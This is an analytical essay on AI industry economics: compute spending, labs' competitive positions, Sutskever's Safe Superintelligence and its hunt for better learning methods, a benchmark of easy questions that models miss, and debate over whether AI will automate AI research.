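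This risk exists whether progress comes from breakthroughs or small improvements. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper would not necessarily reduce demand for chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that compute was getting cheaper but use was growing faster, so total spending kept rising. Suppliers would be hurt if progress stalled and more compute no longer produced anything customers would pay for.

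Spending can't keep growing at its present rate. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But according to Epoch AI, the world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. That total would have to more than double every year from 2027 to keep the leading labs' compute growing fourfold a year, according to a summary by clawdbytes (2026). Labs can delay the need for that increase by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, most of which probably still goes to other uses.

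### Companies that build on other labs' models

Cursor sells a code editor that runs on models from several labs. OpenAI had decided to stop supplying Cursor, but reversed the decision as it tried to catch up with Anthropic in sales to businesses. Companies like Cursor buy models from labs that sell competing products and can cut them off, but a lab that needs revenue can't easily afford to do so.

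Product companies' bargaining power comes from being able to switch models, so it depends on rival labs matching each advance within months. Small advances make this more likely, but large ones that are easy to copy have the same effect. If one lab made an advance that nobody else could match for two years, it could charge product companies most of what their products earn, or sell to their customers directly.

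Whatever kind of progress AI makes, a product company pays for every question its users ask, so its costs grow with use, and a flat monthly subscription can lose money on users who run agents for hours. The company can limit this cost by using cheap models for easy requests and paying for long searches only when the answer is valuable. Serving agents is also becoming more efficient. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much work.

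Product companies also see which suggestions users accept and which they correct, which is the feedback reinforcement learning needs. With an open-weight model, a company can use that feedback without paying for pretraining. In the example of the two labs, this brought the small lab's cost to within 25% of the large lab's. The opportunity is greatest when base models improve slowly, because it would shrink if a new generation did the same work well without special training. According to figures Pachocki published in November, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than in the previous two years, which is bad news for companies that rely on this opportunity.

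### Labs below the frontier

Smaller labs can't avoid fixed costs by following the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that compute made up 57% to 70% of total spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025 (cited in Awesome Capital, 2026). Compute for research and training alone accounted for 58% of Z.ai's total spending.

Labs that fell behind have mostly stopped trying to sell the best model. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Meta gave its Llama models away, which cost it little because it earned its money from advertising. xAI built a huge data centre to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, then agreed to rent all of it, and part of a second one, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Any company with enough money had been able to reach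 the frontier, but to stay there it had to match budgets that grew three- or fourfold every year.

A lab can do well with a model that is several months behind if it charges less or knows a particular kind of work better. It has to copy the leaders' advances quickly and find customers who are satisfied with last year's quality, but this strategy works whether those advances are large or small. Returning to the frontier is much harder. Sutton assumes in his model that every firm gets the same quality for the same spending, so a lab with a tenth of the leaders' budget could catch up only by finding a method that got far more out of each dollar and keeping rivals from copying it.

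## The case for a new method and the companies founded to find one

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to look for a new method. He told Patel in November 2025 that the most basic problem with current models is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

One of Sutskever's examples is a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He suggests that reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, or that labs that want good scores at release may choose training problems that resemble the tests. In the second case, the scores would overstate what the models can do elsewhere. Labs could fix some of that by choosing better training problems, without a new method, so the case for one rests more on how models learn.

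### Learning from fewer examples, and on the job

A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, takes in about 210 million words by the age of 18. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, about 50,000 to a million times as much. Bigger models would not close this gap. According to the formula DeepMind's researchers fitted in their Chinchilla work, even an infinitely large model would still need roughly a tenth as much text to reach the same loss, because extra parameters can't remove the errors caused by a shortage of text.

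Evolution might explain part of the difference. Sutskever recalls the AI researcher Yann LeCun's point that people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. But much of the ability they rely on may be inborn, since our ancestors needed sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and a five-year-old who has spent most of life at home already recognizes cars well enough to drive. Robots, which lack this inborn ability, can become dexterous after huge amounts of simulated training, but Sutskever thinks they are still far from learning a new physical skill as quickly as a person does.

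But evolution can't have prepared anyone for programming, and people learn that from few examples too. Sutskever concludes that people "might just have better machine learning, period". He allows that neurons may do more computation than scientists think, which would make imitating them harder.

The post *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts the top of that range but objects that it measures "the wrong loop". Pretraining happens once, and a finished model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading a few pages about it. If pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together, it is fairer to compare a trained model with an adult when both are starting a new job.

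Sutskever also thinks models lack the ability to keep learning after training. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once a lab releases it. The model can use a correction that is still in its context, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters, and notes from the last one help only if the model reads them again. Six months in a job changes an employee in ways that notes can't reproduce. Sutskever therefore imagines superintelligence as an exceptionally able 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any profession, rather than a finished system that already knows them all.

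Today's reinforcement learning is badly suited to learning from little feedback. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems with known answers, whereas a new employee may get one correction and no score. Running estimates of how well an attempt is going would help, but Sutskever says they only speed up what labs can already do. He has ideas about the missing principle but won't discuss them. He argues that it exists because people learn this way, which shows that such learning is possible but not that current methods can never achieve it.

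### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Critics also point to models that solve very hard problems but fail at simple ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured such failures with 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, and the four questions in each group test the same skill with different details. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools.

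The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter score gives the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If c of a model's six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

(number of ways to choose 4 from c) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

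The group's score is the product of this chance for each of its four questions. A single wrong answer among the 24 lowers the score from 100% to 33% (5 ÷ 15). The five best models averaged 86%. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads some general rankings, came ninth here.

| Model | One try | 16 correct answers | 16 correct, mathematics and symbols | 16 correct, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
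| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. If its errors were random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row to the same question about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16), but it does so 92.4% of the time. Four tries instead of one raise its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so producing more candidate answers would hardly help. Weaker models are less consistent, and across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model sometimes gets right.

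Visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Since 58% of the questions include an image, models went wrong at least about twice as often on those as on text-only questions. Longer reasoning barely helped with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points in mathematics and symbols but only by 3 in vision.

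These results are good evidence of a weakness that reasoning and search don't fix, but they don't show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already tripped up at least one model, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday questions. People answered the first question of each group correctly 90.8% of the time, even though the team had dropped questions that too many people missed. If their slips were independent, people with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Nobody tested people that way, and someone who checked each answer would do better. In the larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and symbols, the reverse of the models.

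Some of the errors fit Sutskever's diagnosis. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely missed the other three. Models from three competing companies would probably share this weakness if it came from methods they have in common.

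But the gap is closing quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both before the exam was public. Between the two models, the strict score rose from 83.4% to 92.4%, and the strict vision score rose from 73.9% to 90.2%. OpenAI hasn't said what caused the gain, but nothing suggests that it needed a new kind of learning. But better scores on this exam don't address Sutskever's main complaint, because none of the questions requires a model to learn a new skill.

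### Whether AI could find the missing method

Patel had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are at work. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

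Patel still thinks the abilities are missing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". But he has changed his mind about who will supply the missing abilities. AI has become extremely good at well-defined mathematical problems, and he thinks it is even better suited to AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, and settling conjectures gives them only part of that, whereas a lab is satisfied if a new training recipe measurably works. He expects AI systems doing this research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to find better ways of learning along the way.

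For this to work, AI researchers need scores for the abilities that are missing. Patel suggests measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that defining such scores well is most of the work. A lab could train a model on thousands of games until it learned the next one quickly, but the model might be no faster at learning to edit video. Patel replied that advances in AI tend to spread. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and both proved useful far beyond those tasks.

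The history supports Patel only in part. Reasoning models spread to many kinds of work, but they brought much smaller gains in fiction and the reading of photographs than in mathematics, and results on the Google exam two years later were similarly uneven. Current models are also poor at judging which research proposals are promising. Patel could still be right if testing ideas is cheap enough for AI to try nearly all of them, but the value of a new learning principle might become clear only in large, expensive experiments.

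Two weeks later Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably take over all of AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for so much data "will melt away relatively quickly" after that. Erdil doubts that progress would explode in this way, because better AI would have to keep getting far more out of the same chips and roughly the same real-world data, through many successive tenfold gains. He thinks the evidence for this is too weak to give it more than a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

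Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Sutskever's complaint will still stand if the AI needs millions of practice games to learn each video game. But if it needs only a few hours, as a person does, existing methods will have closed much of the gap with human learning without a new principle.

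### What Safe Superintelligence has to show

Sutskever is betting that people with a new idea will find a new method before automated researchers do. SSI's first product reportedly has an aim that fits his argument. According to גלעד (2026), in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, SSI wants to overcome the limited memory of existing models and let them adapt to each user in real time. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, describes a route completely different from today's large language models, while Globes, in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), expects a language model. Both descriptions can be correct if the model keeps the familiar design but learns differently.

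SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in 2025 at $32 billion. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia took a stake, reportedly worth $5 billion. The investment tracker PitchBook counts $7 billion raised before that deal, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). A month after the deal, Globes reported a total of $7 billion, so SSI has raised between $7 billion and $12 billion, depending on which account is right. Only 33 people listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn.

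SSI had published no research by late August. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that a hint from an investor then set off rumours that SSI's first model was about to appear. It also reports an unverified claim that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. No test results accompanied the rumours or the claim. The best outside evidence that SSI has found something is that Nvidia invested after seeing its secret research. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest, since SSI had mainly used Google's chips and will now use Nvidia's. Nvidia has made a similar arrangement with Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati.

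In 2025 Sutskever argued that SSI could compete in research with far less money, because its rivals needed most of their compute to serve customers and split the rest among many projects. Patel answered that OpenAI alone reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Anthropic's accounts have since weakened Sutskever's argument further, because research made up most of its compute bill in the first half of 2026, about $6 billion.

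Sutskever's other argument, that a new idea can be shown to work without the largest computers, holds up better. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped build in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64, which he compares to about two of today's. Patel asked how a small lab with 50 ideas would recognize the next Transformer, given that the original became famous only as researchers tested it with increasing compute. Sutskever agreed about the history but maintained that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others. By July 2026 he was saying that SSI had research worth scaling up and that Nvidia's computers would make this possible. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects ten times as much compute within 12 months.

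### Who would profit from a breakthrough

Google gained no lasting lead from its most valuable idea, the Transformer. Its researchers published the design in 2017, so other companies could use it for free, and OpenAI had built GPT-2 on it by 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn nearly all of their revenue from models based on the Transformer. Google is still among the leading labs, but it has to compete with both companies.

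SSI can avoid that mistake by publishing nothing, but secrecy doesn't stop others from having the same idea. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because many researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, could carry information across long texts and make training easier to run in parallel. Once a new model is on sale, rivals can also match it within months, as DeepSeek did with o1.

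How much a newcomer gains from a new method depends on how long rivals take to copy it. Suppose, for illustration, that a newcomer has 1 unit of compute and the leader has 20, and the newcomer finds a method that makes compute 50 times as effective. The newcomer's compute is now equivalent to 50 units under the old method, against the leader's 20. If the leader copies the method after four months, it has the equivalent of 1,000. Even if the newcomer's compute grows tenfold a year, as SSI plans, it will have only about 2.2 units by then, equivalent to about 110. But if the method stays secret for a full year, the newcomer will have 10 units, equivalent to 500, while a leader whose compute grows fourfold will have 80. A small lab with a breakthrough therefore needs chips almost as urgently as secrecy, and it has to bid for them against much richer companies. Dylan Patel, founder of the research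 firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

A large lab could also buy the newcomer. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), and SSI's 2025 valuation is about 2.6% of that. A proven breakthrough would greatly raise SSI's price, and Sutskever might refuse to sell, but a rival might still learn the method by hiring a few of SSI's researchers.

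The ability SSI is reportedly working on might be easier to defend from rivals than the Transformer was. Patel and Sutskever discussed a model whose copies work in many jobs and pool what they learn. A rival that copied the learning algorithm would still lack that experience. The first company to deploy such a model could improve it with every customer, and its lead would grow. But the large labs already have hundreds of millions of customers to learn from. Unless SSI could win customers before rivals worked out its method, OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would soon have the same advantage.
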